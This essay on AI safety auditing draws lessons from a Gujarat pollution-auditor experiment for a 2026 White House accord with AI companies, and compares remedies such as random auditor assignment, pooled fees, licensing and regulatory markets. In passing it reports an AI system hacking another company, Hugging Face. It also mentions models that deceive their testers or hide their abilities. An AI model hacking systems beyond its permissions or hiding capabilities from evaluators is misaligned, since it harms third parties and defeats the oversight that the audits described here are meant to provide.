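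Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just under the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard.

The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the old rules. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, perhaps because the board reserved its harshest penalties, such as closure, for extreme cases.

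Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules. They knew how to measure smoke, but under the old rules they lacked independence, in a broad sense that includes having no reason to fear reporting honestly.

The experiment can't establish which of the new rules made auditors more honest, because every plant in the new group got random assignment, pooled fees and repeat checks together. Auditors could have become more honest because they couldn't lose the client or because they expected a second visit to the plant. The higher fee may also have helped, since some auditors had been charging too little to do the job properly. The bonus for accuracy began a year after the other rules, so the second year's reports give some evidence of its effect, but by then auditors had also learned that the checks were real. Testing each rule separately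 would have required several groups of plants and a much larger sample.

The reform was easier for chimney smoke than it would be for AI. The law set a limit on emissions, any competent engineer could repeat the measurement, and the board could close a plant that exceeded the limit. With these conditions in place, fixing the auditors' incentives was enough to reduce pollution. AI auditing doesn't yet have any of them for most serious risks.

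### What the White House Accord requires

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build large models, did not sign.

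The text is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
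3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

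| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The companies must therefore hire auditors up to a month before they have to finish the standards the auditors will use. An auditor who starts in early January might find the company still writing the standards, and a company that knows what its auditor has noticed could write them to fit those observations. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

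Under the AI companies' pledge to police themselves, the companies choose the auditors and presumably pay them. *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that the pledge doesn't specify who will do the outside evaluations. It cites Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who welcomed the pledge but said it lacked independence because the companies wrote the principles and hire the auditor. The voluntary commitments of 2023 also called for some outside oversight, but Fortune (2023) noted that they didn't specify who would do the auditing.

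The accord also doesn't list what an auditor may see. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight. A company could keep its promise by letting its auditor examine unreleased models and question any employee, or by supplying only a folder of policies.

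Findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers involves publishing them. The committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems an audit finds, but it also decides what counts as fixed. The White House announced no way of enforcing the commitments, and Trump called them "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On the day of the signing, he also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole effort (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

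The companies might still suffer if they hid a bad result. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who could sue if it falsely claimed that its controls had passed an audit. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action because its AI hacked another company, Hugging Face. Such lawsuits put real pressure on companies, but only after someone outside finds out what happened.

Supporters don't claim the accord is complete. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation but says it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start, and the text allows for turning the measures into law later. The accord's board committee is a sensible feature. Since 2002, US law has made independent directors, not managers, responsible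 for hiring the firm that audits a listed company's accounts. AI companies could give their new committees the same power over safety auditors at almost no cost.

### Critics with something to sell

Some of the most detailed criticism of the accord comes from people who run audit firms. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. For example, readers should doubt the objectivity of a firm that approves a company's controls after helping to design them. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent reviews of the auditors' work. The article discloses that Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits.

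Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary linked to the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from careless ones who undercut them. The argument is sound, but stricter rules would also bring audit firms like A-LIGN more work and keep out some competitors. The same person can therefore be both what Yandle calls a Baptist, who supports regulation on moral grounds, and a bootlegger, who profits from it.

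The most worrying proposals would favour a particular kind of firm. A law that accepted only auditors with an existing cybersecurity accreditation might exclude a small nonprofit that knows far more about how models deceive their testers. Desai doesn't propose such a restriction, and says that neither technical evaluators nor traditional auditors are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

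### Choosing a remedy

The main proposals address different failures, so the best choice depends on which failure is most likely.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Companies pick lenient auditors | May send an auditor with the wrong skills |
| Pooled fees | Auditors fear losing a client's money | Companies may try to influence whoever runs the pool |
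| Licensing | Incompetence and hidden conflicts | Can keep out good newcomers |
| Liability | Carelessness and deliberate leniency | Auditors may refuse work or exaggerate risks |
| Government testers | Dependence on companies for money | Needs public money and protection from politicians |
| Competing private regulators | Public rules that are slow or out of date | Regulators may compete to be lenient |

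None of these guarantees access unless a law or contract also gives the auditor a right to examine the company's models and records.

Random assignment and pooled fees have the best evidence, from the Gujarat experiment, but industries resist them. In 2010 the US Senate approved Senator Al Franken's amendment to have a public board choose which agencies rate complex securities. The final law required a study first, and regulators never adopted the system.

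The companies could easily afford a pool. If each of the six signatories paid $10 million a year, the total would be $60 million, which Anthropic spends on computing in little more than half a day. Deciding who controls the pool would be harder. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what users may post, through an irrevocable trust. *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, 2026) draws on the experience of serving on that board to assess what oversight of AI would need. A trust protects members from losing their pay over one unwelcome decision, but the company can still refuse to expand the board's powers or budget.

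Licensing works best when somebody also inspects the licensed auditors. After the accounting scandal at Enron, Congress created a board that inspects the auditors of companies listed in the US. Some foreign governments wouldn't let its inspectors in, which created a rough natural experiment. Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that auditors the board could inspect warned more often than those it couldn't that a client might fail or had weak financial controls. The countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways, but the result fits what happened in Gujarat, where auditors also knew that their work might be checked.

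Liability has a worse record. The 2010 law exposed rating agencies to lawsuits over ratings that appeared in official sales documents for new securities. The agencies responded by refusing to let anyone quote their ratings in those documents, and the market for some securities stopped until regulators waived the requirement to include ratings. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang later found no sign that the law had made corporate bond ratings more accurate. The agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, which protects them from blame without helping investors. An AI auditor that could be ruined by missing one danger might also give too many warnings. Some critics of the accord prefer to make developers liable, which avoids this problem and gives developers a reason to want an honest auditor.

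Government testers don't need the companies' fees, but the US testing centre gets access to AI models through agreements with the companies. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). More inspections don't always help. In a second experiment in Gujarat, Duflo and her colleagues roughly doubled the number of visits to some plants and found little effect on average pollution. The extra visits went mostly to plants whose violations were too small for the board to punish.

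### Letting private regulators compete

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a more ambitious system called a regulatory market. It would work in four steps:

1. The government sets a target, such as a maximum acceptable rate of serious accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve it.
3. Every AI company has to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but may choose which one.
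4. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients miss the target.

Private regulators could pay higher salaries than governments can and change their methods as models change. Ball's 2025 framework for private governance is similar, except that joining would be voluntary and companies that joined would get some protection from lawsuits. This protection would encourage companies to join, but it would weaken one of their reasons to be careful.

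Companies may choose the most lenient regulator, as banks could choose the most generous rating agency, so the system depends on the government's checks on regulators. *Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, uses a mathematical model to show that it is easy to pay private regulators in a way that backfires. If regulators earn a reward only for catching unsafe companies, companies learn to behave well when regulators are careful. The careful regulators then catch nobody, earn nothing and stop investing in better tests. In the model, it works better to pay every regulator by default and withhold the money from any that missed a danger it should have caught.

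This solution needs someone who can find out what the regulator missed. Complaints and repeat tests would reveal many of the regulator's mistakes on common failures, such as chatbots that leak private data. But with rare catastrophes, there might be no proof that a regulator is bad until one happens.

### Too few qualified auditors

All of these remedies would draw on the same small group of people. If each of the six signatories needed a team of 15 auditors, the teams would require 90 people, or 15% of the roughly 600 who did full-time technical research on AI safety in 2025, many of whom worked at the companies. The companies can also pay these researchers more than almost anyone else can, and an auditor who hopes for a job at the company next year has a conflict of interest even if a public pool pays the fee.

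Traditional audit firms have many staff who can examine records and controls, and some are already combining with technical testers. Desai describes a new service from the main American accountants' association and the firm AIUC, which pairs a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. This could work well for checking who has access to a model's weights, but is less likely to reveal whether a model is hiding its abilities.

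Experts are so scarce that assigning auditors purely at random would waste their skills, since it might send a biologist to check network security. A public body could instead choose at random among the auditors qualified for each risk, and a separate team of experts could repeat a sample of their tests. Repeating a fifth of the tests would take far fewer people than a second full audit, and the auditors would not know in advance which tests the team would repeat.
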